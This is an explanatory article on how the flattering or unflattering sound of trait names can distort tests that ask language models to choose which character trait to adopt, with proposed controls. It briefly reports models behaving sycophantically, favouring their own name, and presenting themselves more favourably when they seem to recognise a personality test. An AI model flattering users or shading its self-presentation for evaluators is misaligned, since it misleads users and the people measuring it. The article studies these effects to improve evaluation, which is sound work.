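# Social Desirability of Trait Names in Tests of Which Character Traits a Language Model Chooses

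## What is a trait-choice test, and how could trait names distort it?

A trait-choice test studies the character of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester offers the model two or more traits and records which one it adopts, or which one it selects as the better description of itself. Developers now train their assistants to have a particular character, such as a curious or warm one, and need a way to tell whether this "character training" worked. There is no standard method, and Nathan Lambert, who researches character training, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as of 2026 the field does not know exactly how to study it.

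Suppose a model is asked to choose between "honest" and "manipulative", and it picks "honest". It may do so because it tells users the truth, even when a lie would please them more. It may also do so because "honest" is a compliment and "manipulative" is an insult, and training on human writing and then on human approval could lead a model to favor compliments. In that case, even a model that constantly deceived its users could pick "honest". Both explanations can be true of the same model, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to the choice.

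Anyone who treats a model's choice of trait as evidence of how it behaves is making a claim about a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, whatever the model says about itself. *Trait Inference*, an encyclopedia entry on how people judge one another, also calls underlying characteristics "stable dispositions". A model is disposed to be honest if, for example, it points out the mistake in a user's sums whether the user is friendly, angry or in a hurry, even when nobody has mentioned honesty.

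A trait name has both descriptive content, the information it gives about behaviour, and evaluative loading, the praise or blame it conveys. "Blunt" and "direct" describe much the same conduct, stating things without softening them, but "direct" sounds better. *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception* (1970) reviewed the evidence on how traits go together in people's judgements and concluded that evaluation and description matter to a comparable degree. The two are harder to separate in some names than in others. "Direct" is an easy alternative to "blunt", but a word that means "honest" and carries no approval is much harder to find. *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984) recounts that a 1967 study sorted trait adjectives to separate the two aspects and left out those for which this could not be done.

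### The test in *Open Character Training*

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest published procedure in *Open Character Training*. They trained each of three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a deliberately malevolent one. They built the choice test to see how the whole character had changed, including traits they had not set out to train.

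They began with a list of 144 single-word traits, from "pedantic" and "poetic" to "calm" and "arrogant". For each trial they drew two at random and put them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The model must pick one of the two traits and respond in that manner for the whole conversation. In the main text of the paper, they describe this as choosing without verbalizing the choice, but the prompt doesn't forbid verbalizing it. The model is told only that there is "no need to state or justify your choice", because doing so would jar on the user.

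The model then answers an ordinary user message from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For example, it might answer a request for help with a cover letter in a pedantic or a supportive manner. A separate language model, GLM 4.5 Air, judges which of the two traits the answer expressed. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), a co-author of the study, likens the result to a tournament of thousands of head-to-head matches, each won by the chosen trait. Maiya and colleagues used 25,000 such judgments to compute Elo scores, a rating system also used in chess. A player gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a strong opponent. They computed the scores before and after character training and looked at how far each trait's score had moved.

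A list of 144 traits yields 10,296 possible pairs, so even if all 25,000 judgments went into a single ranking, each pair would come up only two or three times on average. Each trait would appear in about 350 judgments. The ranking therefore reflects how each trait does against all the others, and is weak evidence about any one pair.

The pair above is only an illustration, since "honest" and "manipulative" are not on the list. But the list does include "ethical", "wise" and "respectful", as well as "arrogant", "foolish" and "sycophantic". Because pairs are drawn at random, "wise" will sometimes be paired with "foolish". In other possible pairs, such as "literal" and "metaphorical", neither name is very flattering. The chance that a name is chosen because it sounds good therefore varies a great deal from trial to trial.

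One phrase in the prompt varies. Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three versions of it, to check whether their results were stable:

- "Choose whichever trait you would most like to adopt" calls for a preference, and possibly an aspiration. A person who would most like to be patient may be anything but.
- "Choose whichever trait feels most like you" calls for a self-description. This is close to a questionnaire item, except that the answer arrives as a performance.
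- "Choose whichever trait randomly" calls for no preference at all. A model that complied perfectly, and could express every trait equally well to an impartial judge, would produce a nearly flat ranking. Any clear order that remains must come from a pull that the instruction did not switch off, or from the judge.

Agreement between the three versions would suggest that the wording of the instruction has little effect on the results. The trait names could still distort them, because all three versions use the same names.

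### Why choices instead of self-reports

The alternative is to ask the model about itself. Researchers usually do this with a Likert questionnaire, in which the respondent rates each statement separately on a scale of agreement or accuracy. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave language models a questionnaire of this kind in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. One item is "Respect others", with answers from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

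Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports because two earlier studies had found that they poorly predicted how people perceive models and how models behave. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, compared the questionnaire scores of 500 chatbots with the impressions of people who had talked to them, and found only a weak relation. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion). About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on humans would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

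The choice test borrows from the idea of revealed preference, in which economists infer what people prefer from what they choose and disregard what they claim. A judge reads the model's answer to an everyday request, so a model that has settled on "supportive" must write something that looks supportive. This is an improvement on a questionnaire, where the model would only give a number on a scale.

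But the model is still choosing between words. Both trait names are in the prompt before the user writes anything, and if the model follows the instruction, it selects a name first and then behaves accordingly. An answer in an honest manner then shows that the model can act honestly when "honest" is one of two roles it is offered, which few people doubted. It does not show how the model behaves when it is offered no role. There is some reason to think that a role adopted this way changes the model only superficially. When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy, which goes with agreeableness in humans, barely changed. Maiya and colleagues themselves found that personas set by a system prompt tended to collapse once a user told the model to drop the role-play.

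*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by some of the same researchers, complicates the case against self-reports. The researchers asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game, as well as about broad traits. When the questions and the task shared one conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in humans, with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Broad traits predicted almost nothing. When the task came in a fresh conversation, stated intentions still predicted some behaviours, but the link collapsed for sycophancy. In the choice test, the trait names stay in the model's context throughout, so the test cannot show whether the behaviour would persist in a fresh conversation,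 as a disposition must.

### Looking good on a test

Personality testing has long had to deal with socially desirable responding, in which people answer to look good by common standards instead of answering accurately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edwards, who in 1953 described a relation between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it. The same paper quotes an item from a well-known scale for detecting such responses: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Agreeing sounds good, but hardly anyone can agree truthfully because of the word "always".

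Psychologists use instructed faking to measure how much social desirability can distort a test's scores. They give the same test with instructions to "answer honestly" and to "make a good impression", then compare the scores. Okada and colleagues did this with language models playing invented people. A model playing an anxious person might rate "Get stressed out easily" at 6 out of 7 when told to answer honestly and at 2 when told to make a good impression. The design measures the gap between the two ratings.

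A Likert questionnaire lets a respondent give itself top marks on every virtue. The traditional remedy is forced choice, in which the respondent must choose between options or rank them, and so cannot endorse them all. One pair from Okada and colleagues asks whether "Am the life of the party" or "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" is the more accurate description. The two statements are about equally desirable, so a respondent that only wants to look good has little basis for choosing between them.

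A trait-choice test is also a forced choice, but it has this protection only if the options are about equally attractive. Okada and colleagues point out that in earlier forced-choice questionnaires for language models, the respondent could still pick whichever option sounded better unless the options were carefully matched. For example, "honest" plainly sounds better than "manipulative". *Open Character Training* drew its pairs at random and did not try to match the traits on how favourable they sound.

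### What makes the loading a confound

A confound is something other than the trait under study that varies with that trait and can produce the same choice by itself. As a simple example, Okada and colleagues removed the two statements about voting from the pool of personality statements they started with when preparing their questionnaire. Whether someone votes, and for whom, depends on their political opinions, their country's institutions and whether they are eligible. A resident without the right to vote would give the same answer whatever their personality.

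A model might lean towards whichever option appears as "Choice 1", and that lean could decide a trial regardless of the traits. If the tester shuffles the order, "honest" comes first half the time, and the lean cancels out over many trials. Evaluative loading does not cancel out, because "honest" is praise in either position. Increasing the number of judgments from 25,000 to 250,000 would shrink the random error in the ranking but would not change the effect of the names.

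In these systems, the traits with flattering names also tend to be the ones the models have, and training helps explain why. Developers train assistants to be helpful and inoffensive, and Okada and colleagues find it unsurprising, given that training, that models describe themselves in idealized terms. The same process could make a model more honest and also make it more likely to choose the word "honest". If so, comparing several models would not show whether their choices reflect the trait or the appeal of its name, since the models that behave best might also be the ones most drawn to flattering words.

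Trait names can also distort the result through the judge. Suppose the traits are "wise" and "foolish", and the model ignores the instruction and writes its usual competent answer to a question about tax. The judge has to pick one of the two and will presumably pick "wise", so that trait wins the match even though the model chose neither. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as judge may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend using human raters and comparing several judges. Their judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example answers from which the trained models learned their personas.

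The before-and-after comparison gives some protection. If a model favours flattering words to the same degree before and after character training, subtracting one score from the other largely removes the effect of that preference. But this doesn't work if training changes the preference itself. Training towards a loving persona could make a model gentler, or it could make the model more likely to pick any word that sounds kind, and "gentle" would rise in the ranking either way.

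## How would a pull towards desirable words show up in the choices?

Suppose each trait name has two numbers attached to it. The first, d, stands for how far the language model's disposition favours the trait. The second, s, is the name's desirability rating, which says how favourably raters judge the trait, here on a scale from 1 to 9. (Researchers collect these ratings by asking people, or language models, to score each word.) The choice between traits i and j then depends on both differences:

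log-odds of choosing i over j = (dᵢ − dⱼ) + b × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means an even chance, 1 means a 73% chance and 3.9 means a 98% chance. The constant b is the amount each extra rating point adds to the log-odds, so it measures the strength of the pull towards desirable words. If b is 0, desirability has no effect on the choice.

A choice between two options is usually modeled as the difference between their scores. Okada and colleagues score their paired statements this way, and Elo ratings use the same idea. On the usual chess scale, one unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

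As a hypothetical example, if "honest" is rated 8.5, "manipulative" is rated 2 and b is 0.6, the names alone contribute 0.6 × 6.5 = 3.9. A model with no disposition towards either trait then picks "honest" 98% of the time, and a model whose disposition favours honesty by one unit picks it 99.3% of the time. In a matched pair, where the names have nearly equal ratings but describe different behaviour, the same one-unit disposition raises the rate of choosing the favoured trait from 50% to 73%.

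| Dispositional difference in favour of the first trait | "Honest" over "manipulative" | First trait in a matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 71% | 5% |
| −1 | 95% | 27% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| +1 | 99.3% | 73% |

The model in the top row leans towards manipulation by 3 units, so it would choose manipulation 95% of the time if the two names were equally flattering. With the real names, it picks "honest" in 71% of trials. This is worrying because a tester who saw only that percentage would probably call the model fairly honest.

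More trials do not fix this. A conventional statistical test (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) needs roughly 1,350 trials per model to tell the 98% model from the 99.3% one, compared with about 65 in the matched pair. Running that many is possible, but the bigger problem is that a model with no disposition would also reach 99.3% if its b were 0.75 instead of 0.6. After a million trials, the tester would know the total of 4.9 very precisely, but still not know how much of it comes from disposition and how much from the pull towards desirable words.

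Even the random error shrinks only with the right scoring method. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score fitted to all the matches at once settles on the true value, while a running Elo score, updated after every match, never does.

A tester could try to estimate b from the data and subtract it, much as Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, adjusts for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how adding length and formatting to the statistical model behind the site's ranking changed the order of the chatbots. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone, and reports that very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time. This works because one chatbot writes answers of many lengths and tones, whereas a trait name has the same rating in every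 trial. A regression can therefore separate the effect of a trait's rating from its disposition score only by assuming that ratings and disposition scores are unrelated across traits, which is a bad assumption for models that developers have trained to be honest and kind. Arena has a milder version of the same problem, and warns that a positive tone may simply go along with better answers.

Comparing two names for the same behaviour would work better. "Blunt" and "direct" are both among the 144 traits that Maiya and colleagues used. If the two words describe the same behaviour, d is the same for both, and any gap between their scores is b times the gap in their ratings. They aren't perfect synonyms, so a tester would want many such pairs.

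### Where the pull could come from

So far b is only a label for the pull. The pull could have at least four sources, and each should produce a different pattern in the choices.

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and people's vocabulary leans positive. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014) used human ratings of 100,000 words from 10 languages and found this lean in all of them. *RICA* (2020) found a similar lean in models that had only been pretrained. When completing a comparison, the models favoured words such as "more" and "easier" over "less" and "harder", regardless of the sentence's logic.

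If the pull comes from word associations, it should exist before the model is trained as an assistant. It should also persist when the choice isn't about the model. For example, a tester could ask which of two words better describes a stranger, without giving any information about that person. A model that still leans heavily towards "honest" is showing an association with the word.

These associations may not favour all flattering words equally. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both reward models on the same data.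 The researchers traced the difference to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. A single b would miss such differences, because one model family could choose "loving" more often and the other "bold", even if the two words had equal desirability ratings.

The pull could also depend on whether the words are about the model itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the good words and Claude's with the bad ones about 90% of the time. Through the programming interface, where it wasn't told which model it was, the figure fell to 51%, about chance. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, it matched the good words with Claude's name instead, and favoured the name GPT less than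 1% of the time.

A trait-choice test could copy this manipulation by asking the model to choose between the same two traits for itself, for a rival assistant and for nobody in particular. Word association alone should make the model favour the more desirable trait equally in all three cases, while self-flattery should do so mainly when the model chooses for itself. Maiya and colleagues' prompt opens with "You identify as the assistant", so every trial includes an identity cue.

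Another possible source is preference training, in which people or programs reward some answers over others. Answers that present the model as agreeable presumably do well. If so, b should be larger in the finished assistant than in the pretrained model it came from, which a tester could check by running the same pairs on both. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so the tester would compare the probabilities the pretrained model gives to the two words instead of holding a conversation.

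Han and colleagues used questionnaires to compare six pretrained models with their trained versions. The trained versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. People generally regard extraversion and conscientiousness as desirable too, so a pull towards everything desirable should have raised both, but neither changed significantly. The result fits better with training that rewards particular traits, and it could also reflect real changes in behaviour.

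Developers' documents suggest which traits those might be. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, matched statements in these documents to 464 pairs of opposed traits. The most common pairs were knowledgeable–ignorant, competent–incompetent and obedient–rebellious. OpenAI's documents also put "careful" ahead of "brave". That pair is useful for a test because people often admire bravery more than caution, so a model that picks "careful" is following its training more than what people commonly praise. Prama and colleagues also had 22 models rate themselves on all 464 pairs, but warn against treating the answers as neutral measurements, since the same training shapes both the self-description and the behaviour.

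A model might also recognise that it is taking a test and present itself more favourably. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on desirable traits rose by about 1.22 human standard deviations as the number of questions in a prompt went from 1 to 20. More questions make a personality test easier to recognise. If this drives trait choices, b should be larger when one conversation contains many pairs than when a single pair precedes an ordinary request, as in Maiya and colleagues' design.

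Okada and colleagues' instruction to make a good impression would be a useful comparison here. If adding it barely changes the choices, the model may already have been trying to impress. The comparison needs pairs of traits with similar desirability ratings, because a stronger pull is hard to detect when the ratings are far apart. Doubling b from 0.6 to 1.2 raises the rate of choosing "honest" over "manipulative" only from 98% to 99.96%. For two traits rated 6 and 5, it raises the rate of choosing the higher-rated trait from 65% to 77%.

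The last source is the judge, which may favor the nicer trait even if the model taking the test does not. Suppose the model picks each of two traits half the time, but 40% of its answers are ordinary polite replies that show neither trait clearly. If the judge credits all of those to the nicer trait, that trait wins 70% of the matches. It would still win 40% if the model never chose it. This minimum distinguishes the judge's pull from a pull in the model's own choices, where a strong enough disposition toward the other trait could bring the nicer trait's share close to zero.

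Some evidence suggests that language models misread people in this way. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' personality traits from their stated preferences. It identified every "high" trait correctly but only 0–40% of the "low" ones, such as a preference for routine over novelty. The study attributes this to preference training, which may lead a model to treat a low score as a criticism of the user. To check for the same error in a trait-choice test, the tester can show the judge answers that a model wrote without any trait instruction, then ask which of two random traits each answer expresses. Any lean towards the nicer trait comes from the judge or from the model's usual manner. The tester can help to separate these two causes by assigning the model a trait and counting the judge's mistakes in each direction.

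### Why "choose randomly" is a poor control

Language models are bad at choosing randomly, which limits how well Maiya and colleagues' third instruction, to choose randomly, can isolate the pull towards desirable words. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to the training that follows pretraining. If a model keeps picking the same option across repeated draws, a very slight lean can decide nearly every trial, and the resulting order of traits is a poor measure of how strong the lean was.

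The errors may also favour whatever is good. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as hours of television in a day, then for the ideal amount, and finally for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number lay on the ideal side of the average. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because most of the spontaneous numbers were between 2 and 5 whatever the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. A model that answers "3" to every question will land on the ideal side whenever less is better.

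The second experiment is more convincing. It gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that 100 people spent on an invented hobby, "glubbing", with a letter grade for each person. Longer hours earned better grades in one version, and shorter hours did in the other. The number that first came to mind shifted towards the better-graded end, although GPT-4 could still report the average accurately. Since the hours came from the same distribution in both versions, the grades are the likely cause of the shift.

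### Common words and suitable words

A model may choose a flattering trait name because the word is common, not because it is flattering. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, had models describe the people who wrote short personal stories and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives. Common adjectives had higher probabilities, so the researchers subtracted each adjective's average across all the stories before analysing the rest. A trait-choice test can't use this correction directly, because it measures which traits a model favours on average, and subtracting the average would remove that disposition along with the effect of word frequency.

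A better option is to choose pairs in which the more common word is the less desirable one. *RICA* suggested that frequency might explain its models' lean towards positive words, but *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* found that the positivity of words is largely independent of how often people use them, so there should be plenty of such pairs. For example, "anxious" is more common than "contemplative" but less flattering. A model should tend to choose "anxious" if frequency drives its choice and "contemplative" if desirability does.

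The tester could go further by making up a trait name, describing the behaviour it stands for, and saying in one version that people admire it and in another that they look down on it. Like "glubbing", the name would not have appeared in the training text, and the behaviour would be identical in both versions. Any difference in how often the model picks the trait would come from the stated approval or disapproval.

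Traits also differ in how well they suit the user's request. "Structured" fits a request for a cover letter better than "mystical" does, and it probably fits most of what people ask chatbots to do. Drawing requests at random averages this advantage into the trait's score, where it looks like a preference. In Arena's data, for example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena puts down to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Testing the same pair of traits on different requests helps because a pull towards desirable words should persist across requests, while an advantage from fit should shrink or reverse. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise argues that the setting a model works in reshapes its preferences between pairs of options.

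Giving each trait one fixed score is a simplification for the same reason. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models compare every pair of items in sets ranging from city populations to jokes, and found that several rankings together predicted the choices better than one. If a model followed flattery in some trials and the user's request in others, the estimate of b would average over both.

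### What comparing before and after training removes

Write b for the pull before character training and b′ for the pull after it. Apart from a constant that is the same for every trait, the change in trait i's score is

change = (d′ᵢ − dᵢ) + (b′ − b) × sᵢ

If training does not change the pull towards desirable words, the second term is zero and the effect of desirability cancels out. This holds for log-odds and Elo scores, but not for percentages. With b fixed at 0.6, one extra unit of disposition adds 23 percentage points in a matched pair, but only about one point in the choice between "honest" and "manipulative".

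Suppose training raises the pull from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else about the model. Compared with a trait rated 5.5, one rated 8.5 gains about 104 Elo points and one rated 2 loses about 122. A reader of the results would think the model had become more honest and less manipulative, although its behaviour was the same as before. Plotting the Elo changes against the desirability ratings would reveal the cause, because the points would fall on a straight line.

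A stronger pull would also spread the scores out and make different models more alike, because the same ratings would influence all of them. Maiya and colleagues saw both effects after training three models towards the loving persona, but models that had really become more loving would show them too. The malevolent persona reversed the pattern, but a fall in b would do the same, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

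Comparing two equally likeable personas is more informative. Training towards the loving persona and training towards the "flourishing" persona, which puts humanity's welfare first, both suppressed arrogance. But the flourishing models moved more towards ethics and less towards sycophancy, while the loving ones became more contemplative and gentle. If both kinds of training raised b by the same amount, subtracting one set of changes from the other removes that rise, and the remaining differences need another explanation. A poetic persona offers another check. "Metaphorical" and "literal" are about equally unflattering, so a change in b could hardly explain a large shift between them.

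Christian and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, one can treat any later model as the earlier one trained on a hidden reward. Up to constants, the reward for a word is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The change in a trait's score is then an estimate of how much training rewarded choosing that trait.

They also tested their method on a change they had planted. They trained a copy of Gemma to favour 10 words to do with authority, then checked which measure recovered those words best. The plain log-ratio gave too much weight to words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by each word's average probability in the two models. Researchers could test the trait-choice method in a similar way by training a copy of a model to prefer flattering words in exercises unrelated to its conduct, confirming that its conduct hasn't changed, and running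 the trait-choice test again. The changes in score would show the effect of a rise in b alone, and researchers could compare them with the changes that character training produces.

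## How is the desirability of a trait name measured?

The formula for a model's choice needs a desirability rating, s, for each trait name. Psychologists have collected such ratings since the 1950s, usually by averaging the scores given by a group of people.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Social-desirability bias*, Edwards's 1953 study asked one group of college students to rate how desirable a set of traits was and another group to say which of the traits described themselves. The correlation between a trait's desirability rating and how many students claimed it was very high. *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items* credits Hanley with the same finding in 1956, and *Social desirability in personality inventories* found a fairly strong link between a statement's popularity and its social desirability in three modern questionnaires.

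The students may have been describing themselves accurately. Most people may be kind and honest most of the time, which would make the desirable traits common too. But Edwards later found that the pattern depends on whom people are describing. Traub (1961), in *Social Desirability in the Rural High School*, reports that it also holds when people describe someone they like, and reverses when they describe someone they dislike. A general preference for pleasant words would not reverse in this way. This is another reason to have a language model choose traits for a rival assistant as well as for itself.

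### Pleasant, likable and socially desirable

"Desirable" can mean several things, and a trait's rating depends on which meaning the raters have in mind. Anderson's 1968 ratings of 555 trait words measured likableness. *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information* repeated his procedure with 70 British undergraduates, who scored each word from 0 to 6 for how much they would like a person it described. The ends of the scale were labeled "least favorable or desirable" and "most favorable or desirable", so even this measure of liking was somewhat mixed with desirability.

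Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022), in *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability*, measured two of the meanings separately. They recruited 822 adults in the United States, and about 200 of them rated each of 500 adjectives on each scale, from −3 to +3. For valence, or pleasantness, people judged how positive or negative the trait was for them personally. For social desirability, a different set of people judged how well the trait matched society's expectations.

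The two sets of averages correlate at 0.99. "Honest" has a valence of 2.58, which converts to 8.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the 8.5 in the earlier hypothetical example. Even the most admired words rank slightly differently on the two scales. "Loving" and "honest" have the highest valence, while "trustworthy", "hardworking" and "helpful" have the highest social desirability. Eight words, including three of those below, are positive on one scale and negative on the other.

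| Trait name | Valence | Social desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.49 | 2.69 |
| Eccentric | 0.31 | −0.30 |
| Introverted | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| Indulgent | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Traitorous | −2.62 | −2.54 |
| Racist | −2.80 | −2.70 |

People mildly like "eccentric" but think that society mildly disapproves of it. The gap of 0.61 is about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest gap that Okada and colleagues accepted within a matched pair was much smaller, at 0.18. A pair containing "eccentric" could therefore match well on pleasantness but badly on social desirability. The correlation is still 0.99 despite this gap because it mostly reflects the distance between clearly good and clearly bad words, and the list has few words in between.

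Raters can also disagree about a trait name whose average rating is near zero. "Controlled" and "guarded" are closely matched in average social desirability, at −0.06 and −0.10, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual ratings spread, is 1.83 for "controlled" and 1.05 for "guarded". Many people must have rated "controlled" as clearly good or clearly bad, perhaps because some took it to mean self-controlled and others took it to mean controlled by someone else. The average doesn't show this split, and a model might agree with either group.

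Even with 200 raters, the gap between two words' average ratings has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9 for words near the middle of the scale, where the standard deviation is around 1.2. A tester who uses this list can rule out badly mismatched pairs, but can't tell a gap of 0.1 from a gap of 0.2.

The list also gives each word's frequency, which correlates only weakly with social desirability (0.22 to 0.24), so a tester can look for pairs in which the rarer word is more desirable. It also rates how easily other people can observe each trait, with "loud" and "talkative" near the top and "unfaithful" at the bottom. A judge reading a single cover letter written by a model will presumably also find unfaithfulness hard to observe.

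### Ratings by language models

Some researchers get the ratings from language models instead of people. Okada and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 short statements and asked how desirable each characteristic was "for an adult person", from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings for each statement. "Do things according to a plan", which is close in meaning to "methodical", averaged 7.93, "Contradict others" averaged 3.23, and "Cut others to pieces" averaged 1.00.

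The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. To compare the models' ratings with people's, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives drawn at random from the list by Britz and colleagues. Each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages.

A correlation of 0.95 is high enough to sort traits into desirable and undesirable ones, but matching pairs for desirability requires more accuracy. If ratings of the 100 adjectives were as spread out as those of the full list, a typical model rating would miss the human average by about 0.7 points on the scale from 1 to 9, even after the best linear adjustment. The typical error in the difference between two words would be about one point. With b at 0.6, a one-point gap that the tester doesn't know about raises the probability of choosing the more desirable word from 50% to about 65%.

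Thirty repetitions can't fix this, because they only average out a model's random variation and leave any error it makes every time. The scale also can't separate items that all get the top rating. "Respect others", "Treat all people equally" and "Remain calm under pressure" all averaged 9.00, which means that all 60 ratings of each were 9. The models may well have rated one of these above another if the scale had gone higher. People disagree enough to avoid this problem, so even "trustworthy" averaged only 2.69 out of 3.

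Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, used more models and a looser question. They asked six models to rate the "degree of social desirability" of 120 statements from 1 to 10 and explain each score. Each model saw one statement at a time and rated it ten times. The researchers took the median across the models, which limits the influence of any one model with unusual ratings but keeps any bias that most of them share. They also rewrote 37 statements from the first person into the second, and the score changed by more than one point in about 8% of the comparisons. Both versions described the same behaviour, so at least some of the ratings depend on details of wording.

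*Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language* (Leistner, Hommel and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models can replace human raters. The study collected 876 German words that people had used to describe themselves and others. About 15 people rated the social desirability of each word from 0 (extremely negative) to 100 (extremely positive). GPT-4o, given the same instructions, rated each word 15 times, and its averages correlated at 0.95 with the human averages.

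GPT-4o's ratings were more extreme, though, with a standard deviation of 31.9 compared with 27.6 for people. If GPT-4o only stretches the human scale, the same choices would give a value of b, the pull per rating point, about 13% smaller with its ratings than with human ones. Two studies that use different raters could therefore report different values of b for the same model.

Leistner and colleagues also tested an encoder, a smaller language model that turns text into numbers, which Hommel had trained to predict human desirability ratings from 14 earlier studies. Its predictions correlated with the new human ratings at 0.92 for words in its training data, but only 0.65 for other words. This gap is a reason for caution about the high figures for larger models too, because the human ratings that Okada and colleagues used as their benchmark are freely available online, and the training data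 of GPT-5 and Gemini may include some of them.

Human ratings may be cheap enough to collect. In the German study, averages from about 15 people had a reliability of 0.98, and each person rated around 175 words for €10. The 144 traits that Maiya and colleagues used would fit into one such session, so 15 raters would cost about €150, plus the cost of replacing careless ones (the study excluded 26% of its raters). The averages would be accurate to roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9. That's enough to estimate b across the whole list, but matching traits closely on desirability would need more raters.

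### Desirable for whom?

Different groups of people usually produce similar average ratings. *Desirability Scale Values and Dispersions for MMPI Items* reports a correlation of 0.964 between two sets of ratings of statements from a clinical personality questionnaire. Traub lists studies that found significant agreement between American college students and groups as different as Norwegians and psychiatric patients. But he also reports Messick's 1960 objection that averaging hides the disagreements within each group, so two groups will show a high correlation unless each is very uniform and the two differ a great deal.

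Statements matched for desirability in one group may not be matched in another, as Diers showed in *The stability of social desirability judgments* (1958). Edwards had built a questionnaire from pairs of statements that American students found about equally desirable. Diers collected new ratings from 226 Canadian students, 70 Hungarian students and 40 female delinquents in Canada. Every group's ratings correlated significantly with Edwards's, but the pairs stayed matched only for the Canadian students. The Hungarians valued order and aggression more than the North American students did, and the delinquents valued autonomy more and achievement less. A Hungarian student who chose the orderly statement in a pair may therefore have done so only because it sounded more desirable to Hungarians.

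Language models may raise the same problem in a new form, because what people admire in an adult is not always what they want from an AI assistant. Okada and colleagues asked about an adult person. Li and colleagues named no role when they collected ratings, then asked the tested models which statements were most similar to "your nature as an AI". Three trait names show how far the standards could diverge:

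- "Emotional" may suggest warmth in a friend. In an assistant it could suggest that the program is faking feelings or playing on the user's.
- "Ambitious" is usually praise for someone starting a career, but an ambitious AI system sounds like one that wants more power than its users have given it.
- "Obedient" is faint praise for an adult. Developers' documents tend to favour obedience over rebellion, as Prama and colleagues found, although few people would want an assistant that obeys a request to help with a crime.

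Suppose a tester pairs "obedient" with another trait because both score 5 for an adult, but "obedient" scores 8 for an assistant. If the model follows the assistant standard and b is 0.6, it will pick "obedient" 86% of the time even if it has no disposition towards obedience. Because the pair looks matched, the tester would probably conclude that the model is obedient.

The right standard depends on where a model's pull toward desirable trait names comes from, which isn't obvious in advance. A pull picked up from ordinary human writing should follow ratings of how desirable a trait is in an adult, while one from preference training should follow ratings for an assistant. The tester can collect both and see which predicts the model's choices better. Most words will probably score about the same on both, so the list should include plenty of words like "obedient" and "ambitious", which are likely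 to score differently. The choice of raters also matters, because a company that sells assistants to businesses and a teenager who talks to one every evening may want quite different things from it.

### When the tested model supplies the ratings

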